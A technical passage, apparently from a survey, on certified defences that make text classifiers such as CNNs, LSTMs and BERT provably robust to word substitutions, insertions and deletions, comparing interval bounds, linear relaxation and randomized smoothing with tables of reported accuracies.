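Jia and colleagues tested five networks. The bag-of-words networks average or add up the word vectors, so they ignore word order. Each cell of the table gives accuracy under the genetic attack, then certified accuracy, both in per cent.

| Dataset and network | Normal training | Data augmentation | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 9.6 / 0.8 | 34.6 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
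| IMDB, CNN | 7.9 / 0.1 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9 / 0.0 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 40.5 / 2.3 | 68.5 / 7.7 | 75.0 / 72.7 |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3 / 1.4 | 70.8 / 1.4 | 73.7 / 72.4 |

Data augmentation here adds four randomly altered copies of each training text. On SNLI, where the attacker may change only the second of two short sentences, its accuracy under attack comes within three to seven points of that of certified training. On the much longer film reviews it falls far behind, probably because four random copies cover a negligible fraction of the permitted variants. Interval bounds cannot certify the networks it produces in either case.

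Certified training lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81% for the CNN on IMDB and from 83% to 79% for the bag-of-words network on SNLI. Overfitting does not explain the CNN's drop, since the certified CNN reached only 86% even on its training reviews, less than the normally trained CNN scored on unseen reviews. Making the network deeper or wider did not help, and Jia and colleagues suggest that tighter bounds or better optimization might.

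The errors that remained after certified training were milder. When the attack flipped a correct label, the certified CNN had been more than 70% confident in that label in only 14% of cases, compared with 92% for the normally trained CNN. The attack either succeeded against the certified CNN after changing a couple of words or failed, whereas it often defeated the other networks by accumulating many changes.

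Huang and colleagues compared training methods on shorter texts. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, accuracy under the HotFlip attack, and true robust accuracy, which they found by checking every permitted variant.

| Dataset and budget | Normal training | Data augmentation | Adversarial training | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 3 typos | 79.8 / 36.5 / 10.3 | 79.8 / 37.8 / 13.7 | 79.0 / 74.9 / 25.8 | 74.2 / 73.1 / 73.1 |
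| SST, 3 synonyms | 84.8 / 71.3 / 69.8 | 85.4 / 72.7 / 71.6 | 85.0 / 76.8 / 74.6 | 81.7 / 77.2 / 76.5 |
| AG News, 2 typos | 89.5 / 75.4 / 65.1 | 88.4 / 77.5 / 72.0 | 90.5 / 85.5 / 81.6 | 87.6 / 87.1 / 87.1 |

On SST typos, adversarial training left a wide gap between accuracy under attack and true robust accuracy. Certified training closes this gap, with 73.1% on both measures. The certified classifier has lower clean accuracy, but permitted typos reduce its accuracy by only a further 1.1 points.

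The case for certified training is much weaker for synonyms on SST, where the perturbation sets are small. Certified training gains 1.9 points of robust accuracy over adversarial training but loses 3.3 points of clean accuracy. Its main advantage there is that checking robustness takes less computation. Interval bounds take about as much computation as two runs of the network per sentence, whatever the budget, while enumeration needs one run for every variant.

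Later experiments suggest that clean accuracy falls more on harder tasks. When Bouri and colleagues used IBP training as a baseline on the ten topics of Yahoo! Answers, clean accuracy fell from 72.6% to 63.1% for a CNN and from 74.7% to 54.3% for a bidirectional LSTM. Their method builds on *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, which limits how fast each output can change with each input instead of passing ranges through the network.

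Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, report that the leading certified training methods for image classifiers still rely on IBP, despite its crude boxes. One of these methods, SABR, trains on a smaller box around a damaging input found by an attack. The resulting bound no longer covers the full perturbation set, so a separate verifier must issue the certificates after training. Kaulen and colleagues tuned the older and newer methods equally carefully and compared them over a range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. The newer methods were better for small image changes. For larger ones, plain IBP from 2018 was still among the best, and progress since then had been marginal.

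Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers had commonly tuned their methods on the test images, which inflated the reported accuracies. The 2019 text results do not have this flaw, because both groups tuned their networks on separate data. Kaulen and colleagues tested only images, so it is an open question whether the newer training methods would improve certificates for text.

### Why bounds loosen with depth and length

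The bounds are loose mainly because interval arithmetic tracks how far each activation can move but not which activations move together. Suppose two neurons both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and a neuron in the next layer subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but the interval rules give a range from −1 to 1. The bounds for each further layer are then computed from this overly wide range.

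Under the affine rule, the half-width of an output is the sum of the input half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, so the error can grow quickly. If each neuron's absolute weights add up to 3, five layers can multiply the width by 3⁵, or 243. In the real network, positive and negative contributions often cancel, so the outputs may hardly move. Activation functions stop some of the growth, since ReLU turns a range entirely below zero into zero.

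Certified training favours weights that keep the bounds tight, but this also restricts what the network can compute. Huang and colleagues used only one convolutional layer, followed by averaging and one to three further affine layers. They expected deeper networks to have better clean accuracy but looser bounds, and therefore lower verified accuracy.

Input length affects an LSTM's bounds the way depth does, because the LSTM updates its state once per word and the range for each state is computed from the range for the previous one. A 200-word review therefore goes through 200 rounds of multiplications. The bag-of-words network and the CNN in Jia and colleagues' IMDB experiments average over positions instead, so doubling the length of a review doubles the number of ranges to average but need not widen the range of the average.

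This probably explains why the LSTM has the lowest certified accuracy of the three IMDB networks, 63.0% against 74.2% for the CNN. Its bounds are not especially loose after training, since its accuracy under attack is only 1.7 points higher, at 64.7%. The low accuracy under attack suggests that certified training kept the bounds narrow by producing a less capable classifier.

An LSTM can nevertheless be certified robust while carrying information across several words. Jia and colleagues trained one to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while an attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary, so the network had to hold the first word in its state throughout. It reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences, but only after 50 rounds of ordinary training before the bounds were introduced, and the training sequences were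 just three to ten words long.

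## Tighter bounds for recurrent networks and transformers

Interval bounds loosen with depth because the verifier stores only a range for each activation, not how the activation depends on the input. Linear relaxation tracks this dependence by storing two linear functions of the input for each activation, one as a lower bound and one as an upper bound.

### Linear relaxation

In the earlier example, where a neuron subtracts one copy of x from another, the interval rules gave a range from −1 to 1. A verifier with linear bounds stores both copies as the function x, so it computes the difference exactly, as x − x = 0.

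Affine layers turn linear functions into linear functions, so they cause no loss by themselves. The loss comes from bending functions such as ReLU. If the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, two straight lines enclose its output:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The lower line is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1, and the best choice depends on the rest of the network. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and a network outputs ReLU(x) − x/2. This equals |x|/2, so the true output lies between 0 and 0.5, but interval bounds give −0.5 to 1.5. The upper line for the ReLU is x/2 + 1/2, so the output is at most 0.5. With α = 1/2, the lower line is x/2, so the output is at least 0, and both limits are exact. With α at 0 or 1, the lower limit would drop to −0.5.

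CROWN, a method for feed-forward networks that Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, applies this idea backwards. It starts from the margin at the end of the network and replaces each activation with one of its two lines, taking the lower line where the activation raises the margin and the upper line where it reduces it. It repeats this layer by layer until only the input is left. If one word's vector v can change, the result has the form "margin ≥ w·v + b", where w is a list of weights and b a constant. For all vectors within a distance ε of the original vector v₀, the margin is then at least:

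w·v₀ + b − ε‖w‖

For straight-line distance, ‖w‖ is the length of w. The perturbation set is now a ball around the word's vector instead of a list of synonyms. Most points in the ball don't correspond to any word, but a certificate for the whole ball covers every word whose vector lies inside it.

LSTMs are harder to bound because their gates multiply two quantities that can both vary. In 2019 Ko and colleagues found linear bounds for these products by running a numerical search for each one. ARC, a 2021 method for LSTMs, still used interval arithmetic and certified against edits defined as programs, such as word swaps. According to *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, ARC works well only up to two substitutions.

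### Why self-attention is hard to bound

Transformers, the networks behind BERT and today's large language models, are built around self-attention. Each self-attention layer computes three vectors for every word, called the query, the key and the value. The layer takes dot products between one word's query and another's key, uses softmax to turn them into weights, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. Changing one word can alter the queries, keys and values together, so the layer multiplies uncertain numbers by other uncertain numbers twice, first queries by keys and then weights by values.

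Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, presented what they believed to be the first verifier for such networks. They bound each product with a formula, which is much faster than Ko and colleagues' search. Suppose a query coordinate x is at least l₁ and a key coordinate y is at least l₂. Then (x − l₁)(y − l₂) cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives:

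xy ≥ l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂

The right-hand side is linear, so the verifier can carry it into the next step. A similar argument gives an upper bound.

Shi and colleagues bound softmax in several steps, each of which adds some slack. They enclose each exponential between two lines, add up the results, bound the reciprocal of the sum, and treat the division as one more product. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derives tighter curved bounds for softmax and uses their tangent planes as linear bounds. These verified significantly more test images than the older linear bounds and also improved results for a transformer trained on SST sentences.

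Self-attention also makes every output position depend on every input position, so a purely backward method must track all pairs of positions, whose number grows with the square of the text's length. Shi and colleagues therefore go forwards through the attention layers, writing each activation as a function of only the words that can change, and go backwards through the rest. On a small transformer, this combined method took about 25 seconds, compared with 140 to 180 seconds for the purely backward method, and the certified radii were almost identical. A purely forward method took about 13 seconds but reduced the average certified radius on Yelp reviews from 0.946 to 0.599.

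### Certified radii for small transformers

Shi and colleagues tested transformers with one to three layers, four attention heads and vectors of 256 numbers inside the attention layers. They removed the division by the standard deviation from layer normalization, which made the bounds tighter and barely affected clean accuracy. For each network, they took ten correctly classified sentences of at most 32 words and varied one word's vector. The table gives average radii in straight-line distance. The last column is the distance to the nearest real word that flips the label, which no valid certificate can exceed.

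| Dataset and layers | Interval bounds | Linear relaxation | Nearest word that flips the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp, 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST, 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST, 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST, 3 | 0.00000000067 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

Interval bounds are useless here, since each extra layer shrinks the certified radius at least 300-fold. Linear relaxation certifies much larger radii, but they also shrink with depth. On Yelp, the radius falls from about half the distance to the nearest harmful word with one layer to 7% of that distance with three, although the deeper networks are no easier to fool. When two words can change at once, the three-layer radii fall to 0.035 on Yelp and 0.083 on SST, for sentences of at most 16 words.

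These radii aren't certified accuracies. To certify robustness to synonyms, Shi and colleagues would need to check whether each synonym's vector lies inside the ball, and they don't report this. They did find that the radii reflect which words matter to the classifier, because the proof fails after only a small shift in the vector of a word with a small radius. SST grades phrases from very negative to very positive, so they could score each word from 0 (neutral) to 2 (strongest sentiment). Over 100 sentences, the words with the largest radii averaged 0.01, while the words a gradient method ranked least important averaged 0.40.

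Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improve the bound on products. If x and y also have upper limits u₁ and u₂, the product (u₁ − x)(u₂ − y) cannot be negative either, which gives a second lower bound:

xy ≥ u₂x + u₁y − u₁u₂

Shi and colleagues always use the first bound. Liu and colleagues take a weighted average of the two, giving the second bound a weight α between 0 and 1. Every such average is a valid bound because both of the original bounds are.

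An intermediate weight can give a tighter bound than either extreme. Suppose x and y both equal t, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next step subtracts t from their product. The true minimum of t² − t is −0.25. The first bound replaces t² with 0, giving −t, and the second replaces it with 2t − 1, giving t − 1. Both results can be as low as −1. Averaging the two bounds equally gives (t − 0.5) − t, which is −0.5 for every t.

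Liu and colleagues choose the weights in two ways. The faster method sets the weight for each product to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the bounds. The slower method adjusts all the weights by gradient descent to raise the lower bound on the margin, and stops once that bound is above zero. It can stop at any point without risking a false certificate.

The tests covered ten transformers, each on 140 tasks in which one word's vector could move. With one layer, the new methods did about as well as Shi and colleagues' verifier. With six layers, the quick rule certified radii at best 1.8 times as large as that verifier's, and the optimized weights at best 3.6 times as large. The extra precision takes more computing time. The optimized weights did worse than Shi and colleagues' verifier in only one task. That verifier was the only baseline, so the tests don't compare the new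 methods with other transformer verifiers.

### Searching for the largest safe radius

The maximal safe radius of a text is the largest ε for which no permitted change within distance ε flips the label. A verifier checks one value of ε at a time, so both groups use binary search, trying a larger ε after each success and a smaller one after each failure. Because the verifier is incomplete, the search gives a lower limit on the maximal safe radius. Shi and colleagues obtained an upper limit by trying every word in the vocabulary and recording the closest one that flipped the label. For the three-layer Yelp network, the lower limit averages 0.072 and the upper limit 1.090, about 15 times as large. Loose bounds may not explain the whole gap, because a point that doesn't correspond to a word might flip the label at a shorter distance. When only one word changes, trying the whole vocabulary shows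 which replacements are safe, so no proof is needed. With two or more changed words, the number of combinations multiplies, and Shi and colleagues give no upper limits.

### Growth bounds

The methods above compute new bounds for each text. Growth bounds instead limit how sensitive the network can be across a whole region of inputs. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* defines a growth bound matrix M for a network F, with one entry for each pair of an output i and an input coordinate j:

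|∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ| ≤ Mᵢⱼ for every input x in the region

The left-hand side is how fast output i changes per unit change of coordinate j. If a word swap shifts the coordinates by δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the output can change by at most:

Mᵢ₁|δ₁| + Mᵢ₂|δ₂| + …

In the earlier toy classifier, which scores a word as 2a + b − 1.2, the matrix is (2, 1). Replacing "good" with "fine" lowers a by 0.3 and raises b by 0.2. The growth bound allows the score to fall by 2 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8, from 0.80 to 0, which is just too low for a certificate. The actual score falls only to 0.40, because the rise in b offsets part of the fall in a. The growth bound does not account for the direction of each change, so here it is looser than the box, which gave 0.10.

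During training, the sum of all entries of M is added to the loss as a penalty. How hard M is to compute depends on the network:

- In a CNN, the entries come directly from the largest filter weights.
- In S4, a state-space network that updates its state by fixed linear rules, they are exact constants.
- In an LSTM, they require interval bounds on the gates.

Training a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) with the penalty took 25 seconds per pass through the IMDB training data, compared with almost five minutes for IBP training. The penalty also reduced the sum of the entries from 96.5 to 45.3.

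For the LSTM, however, the matrix describes only the last step in each reading direction. A certificate for a whole review would also have to bound how changes to earlier words accumulate in the state that reaches this step. For the CNN, the formula adds up the effects of all changed words, even though each output depends on only one short run of words, so the bound is likely to be very loose when every word in a long review may change.

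Bouri and colleagues add a limit on curvature, which is how fast the sensitivities themselves change. Their smooth growth bound tensor T has an entry Tᵢⱼₖ that is at least as large as the second derivative of output i with respect to coordinates j and k. Their bound on the change in output i is:

sum of Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| over all j + ½ × sum of Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ| over all j and k

For a given network, the new bound cannot be tighter than the old one, because it equals the old bound plus a second sum that is never negative. Bouri and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as tighter certified robustness. Take F(x) = x² for x between 0 and 1, starting at x = 0 and moving by 0.5. The output rises by 0.25. M is 2, so the old bound is 1, and T is also 2, so the new bound is 1.25. Replacing M with the actual slope at the starting point, which is 0, would give exactly 0.25. The second paper's real contribution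 is a training penalty that favours smoother networks. The penalty has no effect on networks whose second derivatives are zero, including S4 and CNNs with ReLU and max-pooling, so Bouri and colleagues use tanh in their CNN.

Neither paper reports certified accuracy. The 84.3% that the 2025 paper calls "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB is accuracy under one attack, as is the 90.7% in the later paper. The table shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PWWS, an attack that draws its synonyms from WordNet. The 2025 paper appears to attack randomly chosen test texts, while the later paper attacks only correctly classified ones. The last column therefore multiplies the later paper's attack result by its clean accuracy, to estimate the share of all test texts that are still classified correctly under attack.

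| Dataset and network | IBP training | Growth bound matrix | With curvature penalty, as reported | With curvature penalty, share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 81.7 / 75.9 | 90.2 / 76.3 | 79.4 / 80.3 | 63.8 |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 77.6 / 67.5 | 89.6 / 76.8 | 88.4 / 86.1 | 76.1 |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 63.1 / 54.9 | 72.8 / 66.2 | 63.3 / 88.6 | 56.1 |
| Yahoo! Answers, BiLSTM | 54.3 / 47.3 | 73.0 / 67.0 | 66.4 / 88.0 | 58.4 |

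On this reading, the curvature penalty makes results worse in all four cases, though only slightly for the BiLSTM on IMDB. The growth bound matrix looks like a good empirical defence, since it matches or beats IBP training under attack while keeping much higher clean accuracy. It works less well for S4, which scored 49.4% under PWWS on IMDB. The comparison also leaves out the main advantage of IBP training, which is that it produces a network with a usable proof of robustness.

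### How large a network can be certified

The largest transformers that Liu and colleagues verified have six layers and vectors of 512 numbers. In the standard layout, they have about 9.4 million weights, not counting the word vectors. The certificates cover changes to only one word. Large language models in use in 2026 have billions of weights, and the biggest have hundreds of billions or more. A model with 100 billion weights is about 10,000 times the size of Liu and colleagues' network.

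Growth bounds have not closed this gap. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* reports 90.6% accuracy on IMDB under the TextFooler attack for its defence of BERT-based classifiers, compared with 10.3% for undefended BERT. But the paper derives growth bound matrices only for LSTMs, S4 and CNNs. When BERT supplies the input vectors to one of these networks, the matrix doesn't limit how far a changed word can move BERT's output.

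Shi and colleagues left BERT out of their 2020 experiments because they considered it too difficult to verify tightly. In 2026, Liu and colleagues included TinyBERT in their tests, a compressed version with four layers instead of the standard twelve.

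## Randomized smoothing over word substitutions and masks

Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote of a classifier's predictions on randomly altered copies of a text. It works on networks of any size because the verifier needs only their outputs. To prove robustness, the verifier calculates how far an attacker could shift the vote by changing the text. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed the best-known version for images in 2019, adding a little random noise to every pixel. Words can't be changed by small amounts like pixels, so in *SAFER* Ye and colleagues replaced them at random. They believed their method was the first to reach a useful certified accuracy on a network as large as BERT.

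### How far an attacker can shift the vote

Ye and colleagues give every word a random set, which is the list of words from which the verifier draws replacements. It is usually larger than the synonym set, from which the attacker chooses. To certify a text, the verifier takes these steps:

1. Replace each word with a random draw from its random set, giving every member the same chance and drawing for each position separately.
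2. Run the base classifier on the resulting copy and record the label.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and compute each label's share of the votes.
4. Compute q, the most that any label's share can change when the attacker swaps words.
5. Issue a certificate if the winning label leads the runner-up by more than 2q.

The value of q depends on how much the random sets overlap. Suppose the attacker replaces "good" with "fine", each word has a random set of 100 words, and the two sets share 95 of them. We can pair the draws for the original text with the draws for the altered text so that both get the same word 95% of the time. When they do, the two copies are identical, so the base classifier gives them the same label. The labels can differ in only the remaining 5% of pairs, so no label's share can change by more than 0.05.

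If the attacker swaps several words, two copies are certain to be identical only when the draws match at every position. The draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply. Let oᵢ be the overlap at position i, meaning the smallest share of its random set that the original word has in common with any of its synonyms. Then:

q = 1 − o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ

If the attacker may change at most R words, the product includes only the R smallest overlaps. The lead must exceed 2q because the top class's probability can fall by up to q while the runner-up's rises by up to q.

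For example, suppose a text has votes of 0.90 and 0.10, a lead of 0.80. If it has three replaceable words with overlaps of 0.95, 0.98 and 1, the product is 0.931 and q is 0.069. The lead is far above 2q = 0.138, so the text gets a certificate. Even after the worst attack, the votes would be about 0.83 and 0.17.

If a text has twenty replaceable words, each with an overlap of 0.95, the product falls to 0.36 and q rises to 0.64. Then 2q is 1.28, which is more than the lead from a unanimous vote, so the method cannot certify any such text. With a lead of 0.80 and the same overlaps, it can certify a text with nine replaceable words but not one with ten.

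This bound assumes a worst-case base classifier, where as many of the winner's votes as possible come from copies that the altered text cannot produce, and every newly possible copy votes for the runner-up. Ye and colleagues prove that such a classifier always exists for the observed votes, so the two vote shares and the overlaps alone cannot give a better bound. Real classifiers are unlikely to match this worst case, so some texts go uncertified even though no permitted swap would change the vote.

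### What the certificate applies to

Only the voting classifier has the guarantee, so anyone who wants it has to deploy that classifier and run the network many times on every text.

The guarantee is also statistical. Ye and colleagues estimate the vote shares from n = 5,000 copies per text and accept a risk δ of 1% of certifying a text that fails the test. To allow for sampling error, they require the observed lead to exceed 2q by:

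2 × √((ln(1/δ) + ln(number of labels)) / 2n)

With two labels this is 0.046, so in the three-word example the lead has to exceed 0.184 instead of 0.138. Testing 1,250 IMDB reviews required 6.25 million runs of the base classifier, while interval bounds would need the equivalent of about 2,500.

The certificate applies to the label that would win a vote over every possible copy. In use, a classifier that samples only a few hundred copies can still return the wrong label by chance if an attack brings that full vote close to a tie.

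### More noise, less accuracy

Film reviews have hundreds of words, so the random sets must overlap almost completely. With 100 replaceable words and an overlap of 0.99 for each, q is already 0.63. To get enough overlap, Ye and colleagues group all the words that chains of synonyms can reach from the original word, then use the K words most similar to it as its random set. If the group has no more than K words, they all have the same random set, so the overlap between any two is exactly 1 and the random copies don't depend on which of them the attacker chose.

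A larger K makes more overlaps equal to 1, but it also fills the copies with less closely related words. Ye and colleagues measured both effects with a CNN on IMDB:

| K | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47 | 65.58 |
| 50 | 88.48 | 77.32 |
| 100 | 88.09 | 81.16 |
| 250 | 84.83 | 79.98 |
| 1,000 | 67.54 | 65.13 |

At K = 20 the voting classifier is accurate, but the verifier fails to certify many of the correct predictions. At K = 1,000 it certifies nearly all of them, but the copies lose so much content that clean accuracy drops to 67.54%. Certified accuracy is highest at K = 100. Ye and colleagues train the base classifier on randomly altered copies of the training reviews so that it learns to classify altered text.

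The method's main advantage is that it can use a better base classifier. With the CNN, its certified accuracy of 81.16% is only slightly above what Ye and colleagues obtained with the interval methods of Jia and colleagues (79.74%) and Huang and colleagues (78.74%). With BERT, certified accuracy rises to 87.35%. An undefended BERT had a clean accuracy of 91% but only 20.1% under the TextFooler attack. Neither approach is much use on Amazon reviews with five possible labels, where smoothing certified 24.92% of the texts and the better interval method certified 14.00%.

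These results depend heavily on the synonym table. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, tested the method with BERT on the more complicated table from Jia and colleagues. Its certified accuracy on IMDB was 69.20%, barely above the 68.60% for interval bounds with a CNN. Zhao and colleagues attribute this result to the table's chains of synonyms, which connect many unrelated words and require the verifier to use very noisy copies of the text.

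WordDP (Wang et al., 2021) derives the same kind of certificate from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much changing one record can affect the output of a randomized calculation.

### Hiding words instead of replacing them

Ye and colleagues' certificate covers only the synonyms in the verifier's own table, but a real attacker can use any words. RanMASK, introduced by Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, doesn't need a table. It replaces a fixed share of the words in each copy with the blank that BERT and similar models learn to fill in during pretraining. If the blanks cover every word the attacker changed, the copy is the same as one made from the original text, whatever the attacker wrote.

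The attacker can therefore affect only the copies that show at least one changed word. Suppose a text has h words, each copy shows k of them, and the attacker changes d. Writing C(h, k) for the number of ways to choose k words out of h, the share of copies that the attacker can affect is:

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

AG News stories average 43 words. Masking about 90% of the words leaves four visible in each copy. If an attacker changes five words in the story, 59.8% of the copies show none of the changes, so Δ, the share that show at least one, is 0.402. To be sure of keeping more than half the votes after the attack, the winning label must have a share above 0.902 beforehand.

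Zeng and colleagues lower this requirement by observing that the winner can only lose votes that it had. Let β be the winner's vote share among the copies that show a changed word. The winner then loses at most βΔ. This bound is valid, but β depends on which words the attacker changes, which is unknown during verification. They average over randomly chosen positions, find that β is close to the winner's overall vote share p, and use p in its place. In the news example, this reduces the required share from 0.902 to 0.836.

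The approximation can certify a text that is not robust, because an attacker does not have to choose positions at random. Suppose each copy of a ten-word review shows three words, and the classifier labels 75% of the copies "positive". The attacker may change one word, so Δ is 0.3. The approximate rule gives 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.525 and certifies the text. But if the classifier labels every copy that shows the word "love" as "positive", replacing "love" could flip all of those copies, 30% of the total, and leave "positive" with 0.45. Setting β to 1 would give the correct bound of 0.45 and no certificate.

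Zeng and colleagues tested 1,000 texts per dataset, using RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, as the base classifier. For each masking rate, they report the largest number of changed words for which they could certify at least half of the texts:

| Words hidden | AG News accuracy (%) | AG News, changed words | SST-2 accuracy (%) | SST-2, changed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2 | 1 | 91.2 | 1 |
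| 60% | 95.7 | 2 | 84.3 | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0 | 3 | 81.4 | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1 | 5 | 49.6 | none |
| 95% | 85.8 | 5 | not reported | not reported |

Over half of the AG News texts are certified against changes to any five words, and over half of the texts in SST-2, the two-label version of SST, are certified against changes to any two.

These counts are probably one too high. The published algorithm increases the number of changed words until the test fails, then returns the number at which it failed. This would explain some otherwise impossible results. For example, the reported figure is one word when the verifier hides only 20% of the words on SST-2. Each word is then visible in about 80% of the copies, and changing it could affect all of them, so no certificate is possible even with the approximation for β. If the same error affects the headline results, they should be four words for AG News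 and one for SST-2.

Hiding words reduces accuracy more on some tasks than on others. A news story contains many words that reveal its topic, and a few of them are usually enough to classify it. The sentiment of a short review may depend on a single word, such as "love". If the verifier hides more than half of the words in such a review, most copies contain no sign of the sentiment. With 90% hidden, accuracy on SST-2 falls to chance.

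The certificate covers any replacement word, including misspellings, but also "bad" in place of "good". This is a bigger problem for sentiment classification than for news topic classification, because changing two words can often reverse the sentiment of a short sentence but rarely changes the topic of a news story.

Zeng and colleagues also found that attacks can make voting classifiers look much more robust than they are. With only 5% of the words hidden, their method had 68.6% accuracy on AG News under TextFooler, although its certificates covered almost no changes. When they averaged the base classifier's scores instead of counting votes, accuracy under the same attack fell to 13.2%. The same change reduced the accuracy of Ye and colleagues' method from 78.6% to 26.1%. TextFooler searches for word replacements that slightly lower the score of the correct label. These replacements often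 leave the vote shares unchanged, so the attack has little information about which words to change next. Zeng and colleagues recommend averaging the scores when testing robustness.

### Reordering, insertion and deletion

Hiding or replacing words protects only against attacks that leave the number and order of the words unchanged. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extends smoothing to attacks that insert, delete or reorder words, using a different kind of noise for each.

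| Attacker's operation | Random change made by the verifier | What the certified radius limits |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | Swap in synonyms, choosing closer ones more often | The sum of the synonyms' ranks |
| Reordering | Shuffle words within groups | The total distance that words move |
| Insertion | Shuffle the whole text and add noise to the word vectors | The total distance moved, and the change in the vectors |
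| Deletion | Shuffle the whole text and blank out words at random | The total distance moved, and the number of words deleted |

For substitutions, the verifier replaces "good" with "excellent" more often than with "admirable", because the vector of "excellent" is closer. Ye and colleagues' verifier would choose both equally often. If p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the two leading labels, the certified radius is the larger of these two numbers:

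(1/2ε) × ln(p₁/p₂)

−(1/ε) × ln(1 − p₁ + p₂)

Here ε is 5 divided by the number of synonyms in the list. With 50 synonyms and votes of 0.90 and 0.10, the second number is larger and the radius is 16.1. An attacker could replace sixteen words with their nearest synonyms, or four with their fourth-nearest, without changing the prediction. With 250 synonyms, the same votes would give a radius of 80.5, but the copies would be noisier, so such a clear vote would be harder to get.

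This formula treats synonyms as steps along a line, so that moving two steps and then three is the same as moving five. Real synonym lists generally don't work this way, since the third-nearest synonym of a word's second-nearest synonym may not be the word's own fifth-nearest. The substitution radius therefore depends on a simplifying assumption that Ye and colleagues' overlap calculation does not need.

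For reordering, the radius is λ(p₁ − p₂), where λ sets how far the verifier shuffles the words. If λ is 100 and the vote shares p₁ and p₂ are 0.90 and 0.10, the radius is 80. Swapping two words ten places apart moves each by ten, which uses 20 of that 80.

Insertions are the hardest to cover, because the attacker may add any word. Zhang and colleagues add Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with standard deviation σ to all the word vectors, which gives the radius:

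(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.90 becomes 1.28 and 0.10 becomes −1.28. For BERT, Zhang and colleagues estimate that a radius of 2 covers about 53% of random insertions drawn from the five nearest words, but only 11% of those drawn from the fifty nearest. This partial coverage is much weaker than a guarantee against any inserted word. The deletion radius is easier to interpret, since a radius of 2 covers the deletion of up to two words as long as the remaining words do not move too far. A separate family of certificates over edit distance is also based on random deletion.

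In tests on AG News, Amazon and IMDB, Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 90.2% at the best noise level for each operation, dataset and network. The undefended networks had an average clean accuracy of 91.22%. The small gap between these averages is weak evidence of robustness with little loss of accuracy, because the definition of certified accuracy sets no minimum radius and the 90.2% appears to include texts with very small radii. Certified accuracy falls as the required radius grows, and at some radius it drops abruptly to zero.

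That drop is partly a result of sampling. Zhang and colleagues use 100,000 copies per text and 99.9% confidence. Even if every copy gets the same label, the lower bound on the true vote share is only about 0.99993. The Gaussian radius therefore can't exceed about 3.8σ, however robust the classifier is. More noise raises this limit but reduces accuracy. For insertions on IMDB, certified accuracy fell from 82.2% at the lowest noise level to 71.4% at the highest with an LSTM, and from 90.8% to 84.0% with BERT. Shuffling had almost no effect on BERT, which suggests that it relies little on word order for this task.

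Zhang and colleagues also claim a 64% improvement over earlier methods across five attacks. Most of this improvement comes from scoring the earlier methods zero on operations they were not designed to certify. On TextFooler, the only substitution attack of the five, Zhang and colleagues' method averaged 88.0% and Ye and colleagues' method averaged 86.5%.

### Adding noise to a learned representation

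Zhao and colleagues combine smoothing with interval bounds in a method called CISS. A small convolutional network, the encoder, turns the text into a vector. The verifier adds Gaussian noise to that vector many times, and a larger network containing BERT votes on the results. Certification takes three steps:

1. Use interval bounds to find the range of each coordinate of the vector over all permitted substitutions, and compute D, the distance from the original vector to the farthest corner of the resulting box.
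2. Estimate a lower limit p on the winning label's vote share, and compute the radius R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).
3. Issue a certificate if p is above one half and D is no greater than R.

For example, if σ is 1 and p is 0.90, R is 1.28, and the text is certified if no combination of synonyms can move the encoder's output by more than 1.28. The interval bounds only need to cover the shallow encoder. Sampling handles BERT, which interval bounds could not certify at all in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

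During training, a penalty encourages the encoder to keep D below R. The encoder can thus learn to place synonyms close together, while Ye and colleagues have to make the noise wide enough to cover synonyms in a fixed table. Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on the table from Jia and colleagues, with no limit on the number of swaps:

| Method | Yelp, certified accuracy (%) | IMDB, certified accuracy (%) |
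|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds with a CNN | 83.81 | 68.60 |
| Ye and colleagues, with BERT | 80.63 | 69.20 |
| CISS, with BERT | 90.58 | 76.45 |

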